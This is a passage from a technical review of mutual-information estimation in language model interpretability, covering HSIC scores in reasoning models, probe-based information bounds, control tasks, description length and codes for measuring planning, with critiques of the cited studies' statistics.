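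Stable R² values do not settle whether ESM-2 loses fourth-order information with depth. The fourth-order R² averaged 0.824 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.018. But by the same formula, even a small fall in R², from 0.86 to 0.80, would correspond to a loss of 18% of the nats, about the size of the fourth-order loss in the original run.

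## Kernel dependence scores and information peaks in reasoning models

Critic scores can change with the random seed or even the processor. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) avoids this problem because it needs no training. Researchers sometimes use it in place of mutual information when activations have thousands of dimensions. In 2025, one group used it to look for when reasoning models gain information about the correct answer. The words at those moments, such as "Wait" and "Hmm", seem to matter for the models' performance. But HSIC is not mutual information, and its value depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

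### How HSIC works

HSIC, which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures whether samples that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in another. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two values. For n pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the similarities between all the x values form an n × n table $K$, and those between all the y values form a second table $L$. The usual sample formula is

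$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Multiplying a table by $H$ on both sides centres it, so that each row and each column averages zero. The trace is then the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables.

Suppose two of four film reviews are positive and two are negative, and the kernel gives 1 to equal values and 0 to different ones. If a feature fires only on the two positive reviews, the centred tables of kernel values for the feature and for sentiment are identical, and HSIC is 0.44. If the feature instead fires on one positive and one negative review, the products of matching table entries cancel when summed, and HSIC is zero.

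For activations, researchers usually choose a Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the similarity between two points falls with distance. Points one bandwidth apart have a similarity of 0.61, and points three bandwidths apart 0.01. The score reflects the data only when σ is between two extremes. If σ is far too small, each point is similar only to itself, and the formula gives 1/(n − 1) for any data without repeated values. If σ is far too large, all points look alike and the score approaches zero.

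With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. In a finite sample, the formula above gives a positive score on average even for independent variables. PyTorch, a neural network library, documents an unbiased version that sets the diagonal entries of both tables to zero and needs at least four samples. It can also derive the bandwidth from the median distance between samples.

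### Why it is not mutual information

With the same yes-or-no kernel and a large sample, the film feature from the first section has an HSIC of 0.09, and a feature that always matched the verdict would have 0.25. Their mutual information with the verdict is 0.19 and 0.69 nats, respectively. Both measures rank the matching feature higher, but they can rank other pairs of features differently.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that no function can convert HSIC into mutual information for all distributions. Their argument uses the fact that mutual information does not change when a variable is rescaled:

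1. Take two pairs of dependent variables with different mutual information, such as two jointly normal pairs with different correlations.
2. Multiply the second variable in each pair by a positive number a. Neither pair's mutual information changes.
3. Let a shrink towards zero while the kernels stay fixed. The rescaled values crowd together until the kernel cannot distinguish them, so HSIC falls continuously to zero.
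4. Choose any positive score below both starting values. Each pair reaches that score at some value of a, so the two pairs now have equal HSIC but different mutual information.

The table gives an example with Gaussian kernels of bandwidth 1. All variables start with variance 1, and the HSIC values are for unlimited data.

| Correlation | Second variable multiplied by | Mutual information (nats) | HSIC |
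|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.051 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.011 |

The second and fourth rows have the same HSIC, although one pair shares nearly six times as much information as the other. In the third row, the strongly dependent pair scores far below the weakly dependent one. A Gaussian kernel depends only on distance divided by bandwidth, so multiplying the bandwidth for the second variable by ten has the same effect as dividing that variable by ten.

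This matters for concept erasure, which aims to remove a concept such as gender from activations and keep everything else. The Obliviator method tries to preserve the rest by maximizing HSIC between the original and edited activations. Simai and colleagues object that this may favour activations that suit the kernel over those that keep the most information. They accept that suitable normalization can reduce the problem, but argue that Obliviator's is not generally enough. To preserve information, their own method trains a network to reconstruct the original activation from the edited one and the concept.

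They still use HSIC to remove the concept. An HSIC of zero between the edited activation and the concept implies zero mutual information. HSIC is therefore a sound basis for testing whether any dependence exists, but its size doesn't reliably show how much information two variables share.

### Peaks in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before giving an answer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, studied QwQ-32B and five versions of the open models Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They gave the models 100 random problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and recorded the last-layer activation, or state, for each token (a word or part of a word) that a model generated. They also fed the model each problem's "golden answer", a correct solution with all the intermediate steps,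 and recorded a state for it.

They then computed HSIC between each token's state and the answer's state and treated the result as an estimate of mutual information. They chose the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth by grid search between 50 and 400, but did not say what the search optimized.

Most steps had low, fairly steady scores, with occasional jumps. Qian and colleagues called a step a peak if its score exceeded

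$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores for that problem. The table shows the results for the five DeepSeek models and for the models they came from.

| Model | Steps that are peaks | Average score | Average score before reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.5% | 3.30 | 2.20 |
| Llama-8B | 4.8% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.6% | 3.35 | 1.31 |
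| Qwen-32B | 2.1% | 4.04 | 1.77 |
| Llama-70B | 3.2% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

In QwQ-32B, 1.1% of steps were peaks. The models averaged between 490 and 512 steps per problem, which suggests a cap of 512 tokens. If so, the analysis covers only the beginning of longer solutions.

Peaks are weak evidence that certain steps are special, because the rule flags outliers in almost any list of numbers. It would count 0.35% of scores as peaks if they were independent random draws from a normal distribution, and 4.8% if they were drawn from an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail. The observed shares of peaks all lie between 0.5% and 4.8%.

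Reasoning training raised the average score in all five pairs and made the peaks stand out more. The peaks' distance from the median, in units of $Q_3 - Q_1$, rose from 3.4 to 4.5 for Llama-8B but only from 2.55 to 2.60 for Qwen-32B. The final version of the paper reports the same pattern for Llama-8B and Qwen-14B on GPQA (science questions) and MedQA (medical questions). The higher average scores could mean that the activations carry more information about the answer, but they could also be higher because training made the activations larger or changed their shape.

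Qian and colleagues passed the state at each information peak through the model's output layer to find the token it made most likely. Common results were "So", "Hmm", "Wait", "Let", "Okay" and "Therefore". They called these words "thinking tokens" and suggested that the tokens mark moments of reflection or transition.

Most of these words can also open a sentence. A last-layer state mainly determines the next token, and the state at the end of a worked solution might well predict a new sentence too. The paper does not specify which token the answer's state came from, but if it was the solution's final token, a peak could simply mark a place where the model was about to start a sentence. On MedQA, the peak tokens also included "She", "He", "Perform" and "Admin", which fit this explanation at least as well as they fit reflection. An easy test would be to replace the answer with the solution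 to an unrelated problem. If the same peaks remained, they could not be due to information about the correct answer.

### What counts as a sample

HSIC needs several pairs of values, but each comparison here involves one token state and one answer state. With a single pair, n is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Neither version of the paper states what the n samples are. The samples can't be the 100 problems, because Qian and colleagues plot a separate series of scores for each problem.

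The follow-up study *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) used the same HSIC implementation "with a 512-dimensional subsample" of the last-layer state. The most natural reading is that each coordinate counted as a sample, since selecting 512 coordinates would then keep the tables small, but the description does not prove this. Under this reading, the first number in the token's state would be paired with the first number in the answer's state, and so on through the vector.

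On that reading, the score measures how well the numbers in one vector predict the numbers at the same positions in the other. It is a measure of similarity between two vectors. When the bandwidth is much larger than the differences between coordinates, it becomes especially simple:

$$\text{HSIC} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h_t, h_y)^2}{\sigma^4},$$

where $h_t$ is the token's state, $h_y$ is the answer's state, and the covariance runs across their coordinates. Doubling every number in the token's state would quadruple this score without changing its information about anything. A peak could therefore come from a larger state, a closer match in direction, or both.

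Mutual information between a state and an answer is defined only across a set of problems. The correct answer to one problem is fixed, so its entropy is zero and no state can carry information about it. Across 100 equally likely problems with different worked solutions, the maximum mutual information is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The model's state at the first generated token almost certainly differs for every problem, so the true mutual information would start at this maximum. The state at a single later token could carry less information, but no peak could exceed the maximum.

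*Pointwise HSIC* (Yokoi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) derives a score from HSIC for a single pair of linguistic expressions, such as sentences. The derivation mirrors how pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly two particular values go together, comes from mutual information. To build an equivalent score for reasoning, one would estimate the dependence from many problems and then calculate how much each token–answer pair contributes to it.

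### The link to accuracy

Qian and colleagues connect the peaks to accuracy with two theorems. The first adapts Fano's inequality to show that a low error rate requires a lot of information about the answer. The second gives an upper limit on the error probability:

$$p_e \le \frac{1}{2}\Big[H(y) - \sum_{j=1}^{T} I(y; h_j \mid h_{<j})\Big].$$

Here y is the correct answer, and each term in the sum is the information that step j adds beyond the earlier steps. They argue that peaks can raise this total and so help the model answer correctly.

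In the example with 100 problems, the first state already contains all 4.61 nats, so the later terms are zero and the theorem gives an error rate of zero for every model. Real models make mistakes because they don't use all the information in their states. The proof assumes an ideal reader that always picks the most likely answer given the full sequence of states, so the upper limit on the error rate applies to that reader, not the model.

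The measured scores also differ from the terms in the theorem because they compare each state with the answer separately, so two peaks could reflect the same information. In the final version, Qian and colleagues note that the total information has an upper limit and that longer reasoning can accumulate errors, but they still present the theorems as linking peaks to performance.

### Scores above the formula's maximum

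The average scores for the Qwen models raise a separate problem, because the published formula cannot produce them. A Gaussian kernel gives values between 0 and 1. Subtracting ½ from every entry makes no difference after centring, and it leaves entries between −½ and ½, whose squares add up to at most n²/4. Centring cannot increase that sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the products of matching entries in the two tables also add up to at most n²/4, so

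$$\text{HSIC} \le \frac{n^2}{4(n-1)^2}.$$

This limit is 1 for two samples, 0.26 for 100 and almost exactly 0.25 for 512. It holds for any bandwidth and any samples, yet the Qwen averages exceed it, running from 1.31 to 4.04.

Yauw and colleagues also report scores higher than the printed formula allows. The formula cannot exceed 0.56 with three or more samples, but between 40% and 53% of tokens for Llama-8B scored above 0.9, depending on the subject. Both sets of results suggest that the researchers either used a calculation that differs from the printed formula or rescaled the scores afterwards.

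Some normalized versions of HSIC sum the strength of the match over many directions, and their values can exceed 1. Dividing by a number smaller than (n − 1)² would also give larger values. Multiplying all scores by a constant would not move the peaks, because the threshold would rise by the same factor, but using a normalized version could.

### Changing the bandwidth

Yauw and colleagues tested the method on the Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B reasoning models, with 200 problems each in mathematics, code, logic and common sense. For Qwen-7B they varied the bandwidth and recorded the percentage of problems with at least one peak.

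| Subject | σ = 10 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 | σ = 100 | σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.0 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 94.0 |
| Code | 89.5 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Logic | 41.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 60.5 |
| Common sense | 46.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 22.0 | 88.0 |

The peaks disappear from all logic problems at bandwidths of 25 and 50, then return in most of them at 200. The researchers call mathematics and code robust because the share of problems with peaks never falls as the bandwidth grows, but in mathematics that share rises from about half to nearly all.

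The bandwidth also changed which words appeared at the peaks. In mathematics and code, bandwidths of 25 or less mostly picked out punctuation and spaces, while bandwidths of 100 or more favoured words such as "So", "Let" and "That". Yauw and colleagues suggest that a wider kernel smooths the scores and makes meaningful words stand out. That may be right, but sensible words at the peaks are not independent evidence for the method if someone chose the bandwidth because it produced them. The range of bandwidths in the original study started at 50, so it excluded the narrow ones that favoured punctuation here.

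The main experiments used a bandwidth of 50 for both Qwen models. For Llama-8B, the bandwidth was the median distance between last-layer states, computed separately for each problem. If the kernel compares single coordinates, this median is a very wide bandwidth, because vectors with thousands of coordinates are usually much further apart than single coordinates are.

| Subject | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B |
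|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.0 | 35.0 | 96.5 |
| Code | 79.5 | 54.0 | 87.0 |
| Logic | 0.0 | 100.0 | 91.5 |
| Common sense | 1.5 | 95.0 | 89.5 |

These are again percentages of problems with a peak. The difference between 0% and 100% on logic may come from the choice of bandwidth rather than from how the two Qwen models reason. A bandwidth of 50 may suit the activations of one model and not the other, and Qwen-7B has peaks in logic at other bandwidths. In their appendix, the researchers warn against comparing the rates for different models directly. The paper also reports inconsistent rates for Qwen-7B on code at a bandwidth of 50, with 79.5% in the main results and 94.0% in the bandwidth test.

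They compared the peaks with tokens whose prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of a model's layers. Between 63% and 94% of peak tokens were in this group, depending on the model and subject. They conclude that peaks are a meaningful subset of the tokens that take the most computation. However, the group contains 46% to 76% of all tokens, so a random selection would also overlap with it heavily. The higher figures suggest a real association, but 63%, for Llama-8B on code, may be no better than chance.

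### Repeating the reasoning

Yauw and colleagues also had each model solve each mathematics problem three times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They measured overlap by dividing the number of peak tokens common to all three attempts by the number that appeared in any of them. Among problems with peaks, the average overlap was 0.23 for Qwen-7B, 0.28 for Qwen-14B and 0.09 for Llama-8B. For comparison, three attempts with five peak tokens each would have an overlap of 1/13, or 0.08, if they all shared one token and the rest were different.

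The researchers consider the presence of peaks a stable property of the problem, even though the tokens at those peaks vary between attempts. They therefore do not take the variation as a sign that the method is unreliable. Some variation is unavoidable because different attempts use different words.

Their figures support the second part of this reading. In the main results, 37% of Qwen-7B's mathematics problems had no peak. If attempts were independent, about 5% of problems would have no peak in any of three attempts, but 36% had none. The estimate could still be the cause, because all three attempts use the same answer state. If that state rarely produces peaks, all three attempts would tend to lack them, however the model reasoned.

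Some of the overlap may also come from how responses begin. The token that most often recurred as a peak was each model's usual opening, which was "First" for Qwen-7B, "Okay" for Qwen-14B and a line break for Llama-8B. In one set of responses, Qwen-14B began its answers to all 200 mathematics problems with "Okay". A peak at such a token can recur in every attempt without reflecting anything specific to the problem.

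The overlap did not reliably distinguish problems that a model solved every time from those it did not. Yauw and colleagues then classified problems by both overlap and correctness. They called a problem "Genuine" if all three attempts were correct and shared a peak token, "Lucky" if at least one attempt was correct but the attempts shared no peak token, and "Silent" if no attempt was correct. They report that Genuine problems have far fewer peaks than Lucky ones and infer that good reasoning needs only a few anchor points.

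The counts contradict this. Qwen-14B answered 188 of the 200 problems correctly in all three attempts, 68 of them Genuine and 120 Lucky. Only 89 of the 188 had a peak in any attempt, including all 68 Genuine ones, so 99 Lucky problems had no peaks. Genuine problems must therefore tend to have more peaks than Lucky ones, and the definition of the groups guarantees most of the difference. The researchers may have misread the sign of their statistic.

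### Acting on the peaks

The strongest evidence that thinking tokens matter comes from three experiments in which Qian and colleagues changed how the models generated text. In the first, they set the probability of selected thinking tokens to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell substantially, whereas blocking the same number of other tokens chosen at random had little effect. The decline was uneven, partly because the models used substitutes. With "Wait" blocked, for example, a model might write "But wait" instead.

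This shows that the models rely on at least some of these words. But words such as "So" and "Let" are common in mathematical reasoning, while a random selection from a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens will be mostly rare ones. The paper does not mention matching the two groups for frequency. A fairer comparison would block words that are equally common and equally hard to replace but do not appear at peaks.

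In the second experiment, called representation recycling, the researchers passed a state through the same layer twice whenever the model produced a word from a list of thinking tokens collected earlier. Both models they tested, Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, improved on all three sets of mathematics problems. Llama-8B's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, rose by 20% relative to its original level, as it would if the number of correct answers went from 10 to 12.

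The researchers compared their method with the unmodified model, so the result doesn't show whether recycling at other words would have helped just as much. They also calculated the peaks from the last layer but recycled states in middle or high layers, so the states they reprocessed were not necessarily the ones with high scores.

The third experiment added a thinking token to the end of Llama-8B's initial answer to make it continue. The researchers first removed punctuation and single characters from the list of tokens, leaving 15 words such as "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Maybe". On two of the three problem sets, adding these words gave better results than the original model for the same number of tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the original model stopped improving after about 1,024 tokens, while the modified one continued to improve. On AIME24, the modified model was slightly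 worse at some intermediate lengths but overtook the original after 6,144 tokens. The benefit could come simply from making the model continue, which other words might also do.

None of the three experiments used the HSIC score of the step being changed. Computing that score requires the correct answer, which is unavailable when a model is solving a new problem, so the researchers used a fixed list of words. The results would have been the same if someone had compiled the same list by reading the models' output. The experiments support the idea that certain words help a model reason, but they do not test whether the states at those words contain more information about the answer.

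A more direct test could compare occurrences of the same word in problems with known answers. "Wait", for example, will have a high score at some steps and a low score at others. If the score measures something the model uses, blocking or recycling "Wait" should affect accuracy more at high-scoring steps than at low-scoring ones. Even a positive result would show only that the score is useful for choosing where to intervene, since a measure of vector similarity could be useful without estimating mutual information.

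## Probes as estimates of information

Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy, the share of labels it predicts correctly. Its loss is more useful for measuring information because it converts directly into nats or bits, unlike an HSIC score. The conversion gives a lower bound on the information a layer holds about a label, but a layer with a higher bound than another may still hold less information.

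### From loss to information

Let $q(y\mid t)$ be the probability that a probe gives to label y after receiving activation t. Its loss, called the cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log q(y\mid t)$ over new examples. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the relation

$$H(Y) - \text{loss} = I(Y;T) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big] \le I(Y;T).$$

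The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so a probe gives a lower bound on the information. Critics also give lower bounds, but they rely on an average of exponentials, which is unstable. A probe doesn't need this average because its probabilities add up to 1 over a short list of labels.

Suppose a label has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2.0 bits, and a probe's loss is 0.6 bits. The layer then holds at least 1.4 bits about the label. The remaining 0.6 bits may be missing from the layer, or the probe may have failed to find them. Most software reports the loss in nats, and 0.6 bits is about 0.42 nats. Subtracting 0.42 from 2.0 without converting units would give an incorrect bound of 1.58 bits.

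The guarantee applies to the expected loss, but researchers can measure only the average loss on test examples. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1.2 bits, the average over 400 examples has a standard error of 0.06 bits, so a cautious bound would be 1.3 bits. Loss on training examples gives no bound, because a probe that has memorized random labels has almost no training loss and would appear to find the full 2.0 bits.

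The label entropy is also an estimate. The plug-in value is slightly too low on average, which makes the bound cautious. A mismatch between datasets is more dangerous. Suppose someone assumes four equally common labels, which have an entropy of 2 bits, but 70% of the test examples have one label and 10% have each of the others. The true entropy is then 1.36 bits. A probe that ignores the activation and always predicts these shares also has a loss of 1.36 bits, so it would seem to find 0.64 bits of information.

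Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing*, used a variant that doesn't guarantee a lower bound. They estimated how much the image of a whole or half-hidden word reveals about which word it is. They calculated the label entropy from word frequencies (5.59 nats for Chinese characters and 7.12 for English words), then subtracted the entropy of the model's own predictions instead of its loss on the correct words. Overconfidence therefore raises the estimate. A model that is 99% sure of every yes-or-no answer but right only half the time would get an estimate of 0.92 bits. Subtracting its actual loss of 3.3 bits would instead give a valid but useless lower bound of −2.3 bits.

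### When the ranking reverses

Suppose layer A holds 1.8 bits of information about a label and its probe recovers 1.2, while layer B holds 1.5 bits and its probe recovers 1.4. Both estimates are correct lower bounds, but comparing them puts the layers in the wrong order. The difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference, because each probe can underestimate by a different amount.

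Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of multilingual BERT and from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. A BERT activation almost certainly identifies the word it belongs to, so it must hold at least as much information as the word's fastText vector.

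| Language | Training words | Label entropy (bits) | Bound from BERT | Bound from fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.98 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 3.38 | 3.22 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 2.41 | 2.27 |

BERT had the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. The true quantities cannot differ in the way the Turkish estimates do, so, sampling error aside, the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, given 10,023 test words. A shortage of training data doesn't fully explain it either, since BERT had the higher estimate in Marathi.

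Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers estimating mutual information should always use the strongest probe available, since a lower loss gives a tighter bound. They then question whether mutual information is worth estimating. If every sentence produces different activations, those activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, regardless of which network produced the activations. They recommend studying how easily information can be extracted, but leave open how to measure that.

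### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had a different concern about strong probes, which was that they can score well by memorizing. They probed ELMo, a language model with two layers that use context, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

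| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorizing. Hewitt and Liang therefore ask whether high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, adding that memorization is a legitimate part of knowing a language and that a simple lookup table would be the best probe for the control task.

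Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend the distinction in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* by rearranging the probe formula to show that a low loss can come from high information or from a small probe error. When two layers have different losses, either could explain the difference. But for a single layer, a small probe error alone cannot produce a low loss. If the label entropy is 2.0 bits, an expected loss of 0.6 bits requires at least 1.4 bits of information, however the probe learned to find it.

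They also claim that selectivity agrees closely with a criterion from Pimentel and colleagues, which replaces the activations instead of the labels. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task, however, the word determines the label, and the activation usually identifies the word. The experiments don't show close agreement either. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. These correlations are weak, though similar to those between accuracy and loss versions of the same criteria.

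*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports another problem with selectivity. A probe based on prompting reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and what is easy to read from the representation. Selectivity is also a difference in accuracy, so it does not measure an amount of information.

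A control remains useful when it matches a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching an activation (copying it into another run) will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position.

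One control in that study shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate, so the control probe could still use position to predict success. The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, so position alone cannot explain their scores. The average margin was 0.263 for the Qwen 2.5 model and 0.284 for the LLaMA 3.1 model.

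### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is to learn labels from activations. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

Their online code charges for the probe indirectly. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, and they retrain it as more labels arrive. For example, 1,000 labels with four equally likely values might cost:

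| Labels | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Next 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Last 600 | 0.7 | 420 |

The total description length is 980 bits, or 0.98 bits per label. Subtracting this from the label entropy of 2 bits gives a lower bound on the mutual information of 1.02 bits, which holds on average. If a final probe trained on all the labels had a loss of 0.6 bits on new data, its bound would be 1.4 bits. Description length therefore gives a looser estimate of mutual information, but it also measures the effort needed to predict the labels. The per-label figure depends on the size of the dataset, because the early labels, which take more bits to encode, make up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

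On ELMo's layer of word vectors without context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%. Online code length, where shorter is better, gave the opposite ranking, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Which of ELMo's two contextual layers had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but their code lengths stayed well apart.

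Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. They report that this code and the online code agree, which is usually true. But when the task was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was longer for ELMo's second layer than for a randomly initialized version (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was shorter (55 against 65). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description-length probes.

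The choice of measure can change which layer appears better. The next table compares ELMo's two contextual layers on English parts of speech, using Hewitt and Liang's linear probe and Voita and Titov's online code.

| | Accuracy (%) | Selectivity | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 96 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 115 |

The first layer has better accuracy and a shorter code, but the second has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe predict both the real and the random tags.

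### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of probe part of the definition. For a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[T](Y)\big].$$

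The first term is the lowest loss the family can reach without the activation, and the second is the lowest with it. If the family contains every possible predictor, the result is the ordinary mutual information.

Suppose two units each take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the label is whether they match. Together the units carry 1 bit of information about the label, but a linear probe can use none of it. If the next layer multiplies the two units, a linear probe on that layer can use the full bit. Processing can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that usable information also depends on direction, because predicting a label from an activation may be easier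 than the reverse.

Under this definition, if both probes in the example are close to the best in their family, layer B has more usable information for that family than layer A, 1.4 bits against 1.2. The ranking is wrong only as a claim about mutual information. The result depends on the family, so a different kind of probe may rank the layers differently.

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the sampling error. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, it is no more than

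$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise in N samples, and B limits the size of the log probabilities. With 10,000 samples, B = 5 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.27 nats. This is a worst case, but for a flexible neural probe the first term can be much larger.

### Measuring planning with discrete codes

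Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid the problems of probes. To find out how far ahead a language model prepares its output, they estimated the mutual information between its activations on a prompt and its final-layer activation for each token it generated afterwards.

The researchers first compressed the prompts and the later activations with vector-quantized autoencoders. These map each input to a short vector, then replace it with the nearest of K stored vectors, whose index serves as a discrete code. Prompts had 256 possible codes and later activations had 64, so the researchers could count how often each pair of codes occurred and use the plug-in estimator. They divided each estimate by the largest in the same experiment and interpreted only the relative values.

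On sentences from an artificial grammar, the estimate fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first. On a task of finding a path through a graph, the estimate stayed high for later steps. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate step than for the first. The researchers conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task and suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

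### The bias corrections

With 256 and 64 codes, the first-order bias is $255\times63/2N$, or about 8,000/N nats. That is 0.80 nats for N = 10,000 samples and 0.008 for a million. The study describes its samples as very large relative to the number of codes but gives no figure.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried two corrections. The Panzeri–Treves correction estimates and removes the first-order bias. Liam Paninski's method replaces the entropy formula with a different function of the counts, chosen to minimize an upper limit on the worst-case error. The results were "essentially identical", so the researchers mostly reported the plug-in estimates.

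The paper prints the Panzeri–Treves correction with the wrong sign. It describes the bias as negative and adds the correction, but the bias is upward, so the correction should be subtracted. Adding it would double the error. The mistake probably had little effect on the results, since Paninski's method does not depend on that formula and would have given clearly different values if the bias had been large.

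Bias matters more in the study's test for alternative answers. Each graph had two correct paths and at least one false path. The researchers divided the information about the correct path the model did not choose by the information about a false one. On short paths the ratio was 6.3 to 7.6, depending on how they trained the model. Here the paths had 512 codes, so the bias would be 0.065 nats even with a million samples. Adding that bias to true values of 0.50 and 0.02 nats would reduce the ratio from 25 to 6.6.

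On long paths the ratio was only 1.5 to 1.8, which the researchers interpret as weaker information about alternatives. But the two sets of ratios are not comparable, because for long paths the researchers averaged the information about each step instead of using one code for the whole path.

### What the codes leave out

The true information between two codes is only a lower bound on the information between the activations, as with the compressed activations in the nearest-neighbour studies. The gap may be large, because for short paths the encoder reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the reconstruction error was 75% as large as the activations.

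If the model always chooses the most likely next token, the prompt determines every later activation, so the prompt's activations contain all the information about each later step. A falling curve shows that the code keeps less of this information, or that the later codes vary less. Reporting the entropy of the codes at each step would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers tested their method on artificial pairs with known mutual information. They assigned activations to 1,024 values of a variable A and 1,024 values of a variable B, then varied the probability that A and B matched. The estimates were in the correct order for every number of codes, and were closer to the true values with more codes.

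The correct order is weak evidence, because the test guarantees it for almost any encoder. Each pair distribution is a mixture of matching pairs and independent pairs, and so is the resulting distribution of codes. The mutual information of such a mixture cannot fall as the share of matching pairs rises. Even codes assigned at random would pass, apart from sampling error. The planning analysis instead compares different activations, whose codes may lose different amounts of information, as with layers A and B.

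Probes gave different results on the grammar task. Their accuracy was clearly above chance only for the first generated token, and a second type of probe, which predicted the later activations, had similar errors at every distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object that probe loss depends on how variable the target is. For example, a constant is easy to predict, although nothing can hold information about it. The objection is valid for raw loss, but subtracting the loss from the target's entropy correctly gives an estimate of zero information for a constant.

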